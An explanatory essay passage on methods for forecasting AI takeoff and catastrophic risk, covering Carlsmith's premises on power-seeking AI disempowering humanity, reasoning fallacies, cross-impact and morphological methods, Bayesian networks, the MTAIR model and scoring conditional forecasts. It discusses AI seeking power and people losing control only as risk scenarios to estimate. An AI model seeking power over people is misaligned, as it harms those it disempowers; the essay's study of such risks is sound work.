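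Sanders suggested that their main disagreement was about how fast AI will improve itself, and the critic agreed. If self-improvement is fast, Sanders wrote, the paper's conditional probabilities will look too low and too independent of one another. Takeoff speed therefore affects most of the ten steps, though it isn't one of them. A reader who expects a fast takeoff would have to change more than one row of the table to correct the estimate.

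### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance that AI seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Twelve outside reviewers, including Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, then gave their own probabilities. A panel of superforecasters did the same in 2023.

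| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes feasible to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Building it safely is much harder than building a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
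| Some of these AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 30% | 65% | 1% |

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half were at 2% or below, and four were above 10%. The lowest came from a reviewer who assigned 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth.

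The table shows where people disagree, which a single overall figure would not. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities overall than Carlsmith did, with a product of 42% compared with his 21%. For the last three premises, their product is 0.5% and his is 25%. They think people will probably build dangerous AI and then contain it. Carlsmith read their arguments and moved only slightly in their direction.

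The last two rows differ for Kokotajlo because reviewers didn't have to derive their overall estimate from the premises, and he had doubts about multiplying so many stages. The superforecasters' overall figure is five times their product. Each of them may still have been consistent, since the product of a group's combined answers often differs from its combined overall estimate. On a more direct pair of questions, the panel gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than double the panel's overall figure of 1%, though the later deadline may explain some of the difference.

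Carlsmith treats his 5% estimate as unstable. It varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Assigning low and high probabilities to every premise gave a range of about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, just over a year after publishing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He also considers the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build such an AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases.

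To check whether the number of premises had influenced his estimate, he compressed the six into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He then considered how humanity might avoid the catastrophe, and put the probability of that at about 95%. He admits that these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

This chain also contains an implicit assumption about takeoff speed. Carlsmith thinks people have a better chance of correcting failures if AI improves gradually, so his 40% for the fifth premise must be an average over different speeds. Suppose, for example, that given the earlier premises, a fast takeoff has a 30% chance and would make the fifth premise 70% likely. The premise must then be about 27% likely in a slower takeoff for the average to be 40%. A reader who is sure that takeoff will be slow should use 27%, which lowers the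 product from about 5% to 3.5% even if nothing else changes.

### Detail makes a story seem more likely

Most readers judge a scenario as a whole instead of multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Experiments suggest that they often find the whole story more likely than one of its parts, though it can't be. The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains why with an example from when Joe Biden was president and Kamala Harris was vice president. Harris could have become president after Biden's removal from office or by winning an election, so "Harris becomes president" was at least as likely as "Biden is removed and Harris becomes president".

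Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented the error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

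No analyst in that experiment saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes a more direct test, in which people ranked several predictions about President Reagan. Sixty-eight percent thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut support for local governments than to support unwed mothers.

The usual explanation is that the extra detail makes the event easier to imagine. Analysts who read only about a suspension of relations had to think of a reason for it themselves, while those who also read about the invasion were given one. A story can alert readers to a cause they had overlooked. But anyone who then considers an invasion and a suspension together 0.47% likely must consider a suspension, with or without an invasion, at least 0.47% likely.

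Some of the errors may come from the wording. A person who reads "supports unwed mothers" next to the longer version may take the shorter one to mean "and doesn't cut support for local governments", and then the ranking could be correct. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made the error much less often when asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description. Readers of a takeoff scenario can do the same by imagining 1,000 futures and estimating how many contain the outcome, then how many of those contain the whole story.

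### Splitting a possibility inflates it

Listing the ways in which something could happen also tends to raise its probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support in a person's mind, written s, and the judged probability of A compared with its alternative B is

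P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If someone splits an event A into A₁ and A₂, the two parts together usually receive more support than A, even though the event is the same.

In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. They gave "natural causes" 58% on average. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when they were listed separately. Together, the two totals from the separate lists add up to 126%.

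Experts do this too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered the possible futures of countries such as Canada. After working through detailed scenarios, they gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that summed to more than 1. The most open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most because they readily took many possibilities seriously.

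Scaling the answers down so they add up to 100% doesn't fully fix the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives government intervention during takeoff a 20% chance and no intervention 80%. The forecaster then separately considers four mutually exclusive forms of intervention (a treaty, nationalisation, a licensing law and an emergency shutdown) and gives each 10%. With the 80% for no intervention, the total is now 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 leaves intervention at 33%, still above the original 20%, because the forecaster split only one of the two possibilities.

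### When a long chain gives too low an answer

Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps leads to the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

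Arbital lists several causes. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the contested convention in the sixth never took place. They also avoid assigning probabilities close to 100%, so adding steps can drive an estimate towards zero, and a sceptic has a motive to add them.

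Uncertainty about takeoff speed can make the first of these errors large. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 90% chance if takeoff is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, and both speeds are equally likely. At the start, each step has a 60% chance. But the first step is three times as likely in a fast takeoff, so once it has happened, the chance that takeoff is fast rises to 75%, and the second step also has a 75% chance. If each step happens in turn, the remaining three have chances of 84%, 88% and 89%. The chance of all five steps happening is about 30%. A forecaster who keeps using 60% for each step gets 8%, and one who raises the later steps only to 70% gets 14%.

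The chain rule is a theorem, so when a forecast multiplies the conditional probabilities of a scenario's steps, any error must come from the numbers or from treating an optional step as necessary. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to, but that advice goes too far, because a bias in this method doesn't show that another is better. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes do require many conditions, which a forecaster who uses few premises or none may overlook.

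The Silver example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Arbital concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015. By March, traders knew not only that Trump had passed four stages but also much else, including how many delegates he had won. The example is also a single forecast that became famous because it failed. To find out whether forecasts built from long chains of stages usually give probabilities that are too low, someone would have to collect many of them, including those for outcomes that never happened.

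Listing alternative routes can instead make an estimate too high. If ten independent routes to a catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, out of reluctance to go lower, will get about 40%.

Whether a forecast asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or what must go right to prevent one can matter more than any single number in it. If six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. If six things must all go right to prevent one, each with the same 80% chance, the risk is 74%. Lifland's main complaint about Carlsmith's report was that asking how humanity might fail, instead of what it would have to achieve, led people to underestimate the risk.

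The multiple-stage objection is much stronger against a probability estimate for an outcome than against one for a specific story. AGI could arrive by 2043 without following the ten steps, so leaving out other routes makes the estimate too low. A network that allows several routes to one outcome can represent this better than a chain of steps. The exact events of *AI 2027* can happen in only one way, so their combined probability is very low even if every step is more likely than not.

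### What an improbable story is good for

The case for writing detailed stories anyway is that the detail exposes problems in a plan. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called this "scenario scrutiny" in October 2025, while preparing a scenario about what the American government should do during takeoff. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges people with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point, they should ask what happens next and whether everyone is doing what best serves their own interests.

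The group found a gap in its own plan this way. In its story, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either reached the superhuman coder milestone. The writers realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, and also changed their real policy priorities.

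Other plans fail for simpler reasons. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out what the winner should do in the year before China catches up, which a scenario covering that year would have to include. A law making AI companies liable for harm may deter some risky products, but it does little in a scenario where a company with a two-month lead must decide overnight whether to switch off an AI it doesn't trust. AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still help as part of a larger package, or in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI.

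Even a very unlikely story can reveal these problems, because the same problem would arise in many other futures. If the story about the pause has 20 details, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about a 1% chance of happening. But any deal to pause AI needs some means of checking compliance, whichever president signs it and in whatever year. If governments attempt a deal in 10% of futures, and 80% of those attempts would fail for lack of technology to check compliance, the problem matters in 8% of all futures. Decisions about spending on the technology should use that 8%.

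This works only if the problem doesn't depend on the story's less likely details. For small policy changes, the group suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to make the policy matter. If the departure is large, the policy is useful only in an unlikely future, so the story's low probability counts against it.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can reject a firm that has no workable blueprint, but shouldn't hire one just because it has a blueprint. A plan that works in one scenario may fail at a different takeoff speed, so there is good reason to write several. One reader objected to the assumption that everyone follows their interests, since national leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. The group allows for such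 behaviour but wants the writer to explain it explicitly.

Governments use stories for the same purpose. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the British government's science office, GO-Science, contains five narratives for testing policies. They assume no policy intervention by that government, so that officials can add a policy and consider what would change. The narratives aren't mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each, so it makes no sense to ask for five probabilities that add up to 100%. Officials can still use all five to look for weaknesses in a policy.

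The drawback of scenario scrutiny is that it makes writers worse judges of how likely their story is. AI Futures Project warns that people who have imagined a future in great detail tend to overrate its chances compared with futures they haven't written down, and that even a best guess may not be very likely. Writers who want both a tested plan and a usable probability should estimate the probability before they start on the story. If their estimate is higher when they finish, they should be able to name the new evidence that raised it.

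## Cross-impact tables, morphological analysis and Bayesian networks

A chain of steps follows events in one order, but the uncertainties around takeoff can affect one another in both directions. A fast takeoff may start an arms race, and an arms race may speed up takeoff. To deal with many linked uncertainties, forecasters can use cross-impact analysis or Bayesian networks, which let them assign a probability to each takeoff speed. They can also use cross-impact balances or morphological analysis, which identify conditions that fit together but don't estimate how likely they are.

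### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis began as *Future*, a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for Kaiser Aluminum. The American manufacturer gave away copies as promotional gifts. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others. Gordon and Hayward wrote a computer version in 1968.

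*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a procedure in which experts choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40, and estimate the probability of each one. Then, for every pair, they estimate how likely each event would be if the other happened.

The answers can contradict each other. Let A be "takeoff lasts less than a year" and B be "a government takes control of a leading AI company". Suppose the experts give P(A) = 50%, P(B | A) = 80% and P(B | not A) = 30%. By the law of total probability,

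P(B) = 80% × 50% + 30% × 50% = 55%.

If the experts also said that B has a 40% chance, at least one of their four answers is wrong. If they keep the other three, they must raise the 40% to 55%.

Gordon's standard procedure doesn't have experts estimate P(B | not A), which makes this contradiction harder to see. It checks only that P(B | A) falls within certain limits, including a maximum of P(B) / P(A). Here that maximum is 40 / 50 = 80%, so the experts' answer just passes. But that answer is consistent with their P(A) and P(B) only if B never happens without A, and these experts think B has a 30% chance without A. Having them estimate P(B | not A) for every pair would reveal the problem, but would require almost twice as many judgements.

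The right answer to the first question also depends on its wording. Some studies ask for each event's probability assuming that none of the others happens. With only two events, this is P(B | not A), so the right answer would be 30% rather than 55%.

The best fix is to go back to the experts, because only they can decide which answer to give up. Gordon counts what the experts learn from this among the method's main benefits. For a large table, though, researchers usually use a computer simulation. The program picks an event at random, uses the event's current probability to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It does this for every event, then repeats the whole process many times. The share of runs in which an event happens becomes its new probability.

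The program adjusts probabilities by multiplying odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If A raises B from 40% to 80%, it multiplies B's odds by six. If other events have already raised B to 70%, the same multiplication raises it to 93%, whereas adding 40 percentage points would give an impossible 110%.

Simulation produces a figure for every event, but it doesn't reveal the mistake. In the example, the program determines the outcome of A first in half the runs, and B then happens in 55% of those runs. In the other half, it determines the outcome of B first, using the stated 40%. B therefore happens in 47.5% of all runs, which matches neither figure.

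The random order also weakens the effect of a baseline. In Gordon's chemical industry example, the experts judge that more government intervention would raise the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 40%. When Gordon makes the intervention certain and reruns the simulation, the chance rises only to 29%, probably because in half the runs the returns are determined before the intervention. The other three events in this test also end up about halfway to the experts' figures. A forecaster who wants to know what happens in a fast takeoff should therefore have the program determine takeoff speed first.

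Another way to repair a table is to use an optimisation program to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to the experts' answers. If "closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the example becomes roughly P(A) = 46%, P(B) = 49%, P(B | A) = 76% and P(B | not A) = 25%. These figures are coherent, but the program has changed all four answers when perhaps only one was wrong.

Even a coherent table doesn't determine a whole scenario's probability, because it covers only pairs of events. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance and any two of them have a 25% chance of happening together. The chance that all three happen could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, give limits on the probability that several events all happen and suggest that these could replace the simulation. The limits may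 be wide, but a single simulated figure depends partly on rules in the program that have nothing to do with AI.

The table also doesn't show how much evidence supports each number. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, give the example of a woman betting on tennis. She gives each player a 50% chance when she knows the two are evenly matched, and does the same when she knows nothing about either player. They propose ranking uncertainties by the amount of evidence available instead of by probability. Such a ranking would help readers see which entries in a takeoff table are little more than guesses, but it can't replace the probabilities in the calculation.

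Nobody seems to know how accurate the method is. Gordon wrote that it relies on the unproved assumption that people can judge conditional probabilities more accurately than overall ones. Almost 30 years later, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy, but still recommended it to AI companies before important decisions such as releasing a new model. The method's ability to expose contradictions is a good reason to use it, but a weaker reason to trust the final probabilities.

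### Cross-impact balances

Experts may be confident that an arms race makes a fast takeoff more likely without knowing by how many percentage points. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances in 2001 for this kind of knowledge and published a full description of the method in 2006.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method in which experts list factors and the possible states of each. They score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. For any combination of states, a program adds up the scores each state receives from the others. The combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total.

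Here is an invented table with three factors. Takeoff is fast or slow, the United States and China race or have a treaty, and one AI company is far ahead or several are equally advanced. Each column shows the effect on a factor's first state, and the effect on its other state is the same number with the opposite sign.

| If this is true | Effect on fast takeoff | Effect on race | Effect on one company far ahead |
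| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow takeoff | – | −2 | −2 |
| Race | +1 | – | 0 |
| Treaty | −3 | – | 0 |
| One company far ahead | 0 | −1 | – |
| Several companies level | 0 | 0 | – |

One possible combination is a fast takeoff, a race and one company far ahead. Fast takeoff receives +1 from the race. The race receives +2 from the fast takeoff and −1 from the company's lead, a total of +1. The company's lead receives +2 from the fast takeoff. All three totals are positive, so the combination is consistent. If a treaty replaces the race, fast takeoff receives −3 and slow takeoff +3, so the new combination is inconsistent.

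Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is a slow takeoff with a treaty and several evenly matched companies. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, about five people who influence each other's opinions, only two of 243 combinations are consistent.

Consistency scores don't measure probability. A forecaster who gives a fast takeoff a 5% chance and one who gives it 95% could fill in the table above identically and get the same two combinations. Doubling every score would also leave the result unchanged. A combination scored as inconsistent can still happen. For example, a terrible accident, which the table doesn't include, might lead governments to sign a treaty during a fast takeoff.

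The program can also count how many starting points lead to each consistent combination, which produces numbers that look like likelihoods. It starts from an inconsistent combination, changes every contradicted factor to its highest-scoring state, and repeats. In the example, two of the eight starting points lead to the fast takeoff with a race, two lead to the slow takeoff with a treaty, and four cycle endlessly. If the program instead changes only the most contradicted factor each time, two starting points lead to the fast takeoff and six to the slow one, even though the experts' scores are the same. Weimer-Jehle notes that different updating rules always find the same consistent combinations but may give them different weights.

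*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, extends the method to account for uncertainty in the scores. It applies the method to Germany's energy transition, using 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. A single language model played all five experts and attached a confidence level to each score. The program then varied the scores at random, changing those with lower confidence more, and measured how often a combination remained consistent.

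If a combination stays consistent in 80% of these runs, its consistency doesn't depend much on the exact scores, but that doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of happening. The method also can't correct mistakes that the five simulated experts share, and they probably share many, since one model produced all their answers. Ross and Ross warn that a consistent combination may not make a coherent story.

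### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis uses even less information. Researchers list the dimensions of a problem and the possible conditions of each, form every combination, and remove any that contain two incompatible conditions.

The three factors above have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Suppose the researchers decide that a treaty is incompatible with a fast takeoff, and that one company can't be far ahead in a slow one. Each decision removes two combinations, so four remain. One of the four combines a fast takeoff, a race and several evenly matched companies. The balance table rules it out because a fast takeoff favours a single leader. Morphological analysis keeps it because the method removes only combinations judged incompatible, and this one is just less likely.

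Some researchers grade each pair's consistency instead of giving a yes or no. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) scored pairs from 0 to 3 and rejected those that scored 0 or 1, which left three viable scenarios for its global factors. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, but people made the final decisions.

CFG used this method for its AI scenarios. It started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG lists four exclusions, which leave 210 combinations. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future and developed the final scenarios from those.

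One exclusion removes futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG says it excluded this kind of future because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". Someone who spread 100% probability across the remaining combinations would therefore give zero probability to a future that CFG considers plausible.

Another exclusion removes more than CFG seems to have intended. It rules out futures without a treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but both are true if a Chinese developer is well over a year ahead. The rule therefore excludes Chinese dominance without a treaty.

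CFG also left sudden takeoff out of the nine questions because it thought a sudden takeoff would mainly raise the chance of AI with the wrong goals. It therefore never used the strike-outs to test which takeoff speeds were compatible with which political conditions. The writers dealt with speed later, when they drafted the stories.

The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, describes a study of European competition law that had 486 combinations from only five parameters. Kilian's survey, with 14 dimensions, had about 15 million. Even 486 was too many to examine one by one, so the researchers in the competition law study considered each parameter mostly by itself. This can hide important interactions. For example, a government might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five if safety is difficult, but prefer the earlier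 date if safety is easy.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain factors, or nodes, without forming a loop. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one to make its assumptions about AI-assisted attacks easy to see. Experts only need to estimate each node's probabilities given the different states of the nodes whose arrows point to it.

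For example, suppose takeoff speed has arrows to both of the other factors used above, and no arrow connects those two. The experts give these invented probabilities:

- Takeoff is fast: 30%
- The two countries race: 80% if takeoff is fast, 40% if it is slow
- One company is far ahead: 70% if takeoff is fast, 20% if it is slow

The overall chance of a race is 30% × 80% + 70% × 40% = 52%, and the same calculation gives a 35% chance that one company is far ahead. The chance of both is 30% × 80% × 70% + 70% × 40% × 20%, or about 22%. Multiplying 52% by 35% gives only 18%, which is too low because a fast takeoff makes both more likely.

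Forecasters can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If the countries sign a treaty instead of racing, the chance that takeoff is fast falls from 30% to 6 / 48 = 12.5%, and the chance that one company is far ahead falls from 35% to about 26%. Evidence about politics changes the forecast about companies, even though no arrow connects the two. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as one of the main advantages of Bayesian networks, since forecasters can revise their estimates as test results and incident reports arrive.

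Judea Pearl, who formalised these networks, also developed rules for predicting the effect of a deliberate intervention. If a government could bring about the treaty whatever the takeoff speed, the chance of a fast takeoff would stay at 30%, because in this network influence runs only from takeoff to the treaty. As with Plan A, a president deciding on the treaty needs this figure, not the observer's 12.5%.

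However, a treaty that limits AI would probably slow takeoff, and a second arrow from the treaty back to takeoff would create a loop. To avoid this, the modeller has to split one of the factors by date, so that a treaty in 2028 affects takeoff, which then affects whether the treaty still holds in 2030. Cross-impact balances handle such feedback without extra factors, but they don't show when anything happens.

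Bayesian networks can also require a lot of numbers. A two-state node needs 8 probabilities if three two-state factors point to it, and 1,024 if ten do. Modellers usually limit the number by leaving arrows out, but every missing arrow is an assumption. In the example, the experts assume that once takeoff speed is known, a race makes no difference to whether one company is far ahead.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using a distribution for every node instead of a single score, to avoid false precision. It also points out that researchers can model a catastrophe this way without a record of past ones. That is essential for forecasting takeoff. But a distribution based on guesses can be much too narrow, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters found when AI sped up research more than they expected.

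### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project uses a similar diagram to map the debate about catastrophic risks from AI, building on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, begins with general arguments about intelligence, then covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly human-level AI, and how AI might advance after that. Later parts cover whether AI systems develop goals of their own during training, how much safety research helps, and how people could lose control. Users can enter their own probabilities for the nodes in the first version of the software.

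An earlier model had treated takeoff as a fixed step. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) considers only scenarios in which an AI improves itself, takeoff follows and superintelligence results. MTAIR makes takeoff uncertain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post about this part of the model, divides it into four questions:

- Does AI improve itself so quickly that it causes an intelligence explosion?
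- Is there a sudden jump in ability around HLMI for some other reason?
- How fast does the economy grow once HLMI is a mature technology?
- Do many developers have comparably powerful AI, or only a few?

The answer to the first question depends on several earlier nodes. In the software route to an explosion, for instance, further improvements must not become harder too quickly, intelligence must not hit a limit just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than slow physical processes.

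That answer then affects economic growth in the model. If there is an explosion, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. If there isn't, the economy grows at a new, faster steady rate, which the modellers estimate from the jumps in growth at the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. They planned to give this rate a probability distribution covering several powers of ten.

Growth affects the fourth question only indirectly. Even in an explosion, all the leading projects might speed up together, leaving none far ahead. A sudden jump matters more directly, because one project will presumably make it first. The answers to all four questions feed into the nodes for how people might lose control.

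Unless these questions are separated, a rating that assumes "a fast takeoff" could refer to any of several futures. According to the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump that leaves power with one or a few systems, while Christiano expects no such jump and many comparable systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects no explosion, yet thinks the economy could double every few weeks or months.

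MTAIR's "takeoff speed" is a rate of economic growth, not the time between two milestones, so a reader can't directly insert into the MTAIR model the AI Futures Project's probability that takeoff will take less than a year.

The arrows represent evidence as well as causes. For example, an early date for HLMI suggests that few breakthroughs remain, so an arrow runs from the date to the number of breakthroughs. This is sensible for forecasting. But if government regulation delayed HLMI by ten years, entering the later date would raise the model's estimate of how many breakthroughs were needed, even though regulation can't change that number.

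Convergence Analysis counts 26 main parameters in the model, each with its own set of smaller ones, and considers the approach fragile because it depends so heavily on getting the diagram right at the start. It also doubts that a simple diagram can capture such complex and unprecedented events. This criticism applies more to the model's probabilities than to its use by two people who disagree about the risk and want to find the node where their disagreement starts.

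### Which methods can include an uncertain baseline?

The methods differ in how many judgements they need and in whether they can use a probability for takeoff speed. These are the numbers for ten factors with two possible states each:

| Method | What experts supply | Number of judgements | Can it use a probability for takeoff speed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-impact analysis | Initial and conditional probabilities | 100, or 190 if experts also consider each event not happening | Yes |
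| Cross-impact balances | Scores for how states affect each other | 360 | No |
| Morphological analysis | Decisions about which pairs are compatible | 180 | No |
| Bayesian network | A probability for each node, given the nodes that point to it | 35 if no node has more than two arrows pointing to it; 1,023 if no arrows are left out | Yes |

The experts may need only seconds to strike out an impossible pair, but an hour's discussion to estimate P(B | not A). They need only half of the 360 scores if they assume, as in the table above, that whatever promotes one state hinders the other equally.

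A forecaster can use cross-impact balances or morphological analysis to see which combinations of other factors remain if takeoff is fast, and which remain if it is slow. This is a good way to choose which scenarios to write, but neither method supplies the probabilities needed to find P(S).

A Bayesian network is also the easiest of the four to update when forecasts of takeoff change. If the chance of a fast takeoff in the example rises from 30% to 60%, the forecaster changes that one number, and the network raises the chance of a race from 52% to 64% and the chance that one company is far ahead from 35% to 50%. In a cross-impact table, the experts would also have to revise their initial probabilities for the other events, because those estimates already reflected a 30% chance of a fast takeoff. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* warns that collecting and analysing the judgements for such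 a table can take several months. In 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted by two years in less time than that.

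## Scoring a forecast whose condition may never hold

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a treaty under a fast, medium or slow AI takeoff, but at most one of these takeoffs will happen, and only the forecast for that one can be tested. If someone gives the treaty a 20% chance in a fast takeoff and takeoff turns out to be slow, nobody will ever find out whether 20% was a good estimate.

### Separate scores for the baseline and the rating

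The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. For a question with several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared differences for all the answers and ranges from 0 to 2.

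Suppose Maya and Leo forecast takeoff speed and whether one company will gain a decisive lead:

| Forecast | Maya | Leo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 20% |
| Medium takeoff | 15% | 30% |
| Slow takeoff | 5% | 50% |
| Decisive lead if takeoff is fast | 70% | 60% |
| Decisive lead if takeoff is medium | 30% | 40% |
| Decisive lead if takeoff is slow | 10% | 40% |
| Decisive lead overall | 61% | 44% |

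Takeoff turns out to be slow, and no company gains a decisive lead. These are their scores:

| Question | Maya | Leo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeoff speed | 1.57 | 0.38 |
| Decisive lead, given a slow takeoff | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Decisive lead overall | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Maya predicted what would happen in a slow takeoff better than Leo did, but she scored worse overall because she was almost sure that takeoff would be fast. Someone who saw only the overall scores might conclude that Leo understands AI companies better, while someone who saw only the conditional scores might trust Maya's next forecast of takeoff speed.

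A logarithmic score shows how much each part of a forecast contributed to the penalty. The penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, so halving that probability adds one point. Maya gave a slow takeoff without a decisive lead a 5% × 90% = 4.5% chance, for a penalty of 4.5 points, of which 4.3 come from the speed forecast. Leo gave it 50% × 60% = 30%, for a penalty of 1.7 points, of which 1.0 comes from the speed forecast.

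Maya's excellent conditional score is weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of a decisive lead in a slow takeoff were 40%, a forecast of 10% would still score 0.01 six times out of ten. Forecasting many events for each takeoff speed would help, although all the outcomes would still come from a single takeoff.

Forecasters can also exaggerate with little expected penalty when they don't expect a condition to hold. Suppose someone thinks a fast takeoff is 5% likely and would lead to catastrophe half the time, but publishes a 99% chance of catastrophe given a fast takeoff to get attention. If takeoff is fast, the exaggeration raises their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.49, where higher is worse. The forecast is scored only in that case, which they think is 5% likely, so the expected penalty is just 0.012.

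The economists each forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. At the end of 2030, a panel will choose the scenario that best matches actual progress, and only one of each economist's three forecasts for growth up to then can be checked against actual growth.

### Conditions that people can check

Before scoring a conditional forecast, someone has to decide whether its condition came true, which takes longer for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. If AC arrives in 2028 and superintelligence follows ten months later, scoring can begin by 2029. If the condition is a takeoff of more than ten years, nobody can confirm it until at least 2038. Lifland's estimates imply roughly a 20% chance of a takeoff that long, since he told AXRP that his 80th percentile for the time from AC to superintelligence was about ten years, or perhaps a bit more.

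A threshold set in advance helps, but people can still dispute whether AI has crossed it. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, which is met when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this point. Mowshowitz reports that after METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

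METR's best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 falls short if the threshold covers only the speed-up that AI causes. Whether the threshold is met also depends on the company, since OpenAI found only a small acceleration on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

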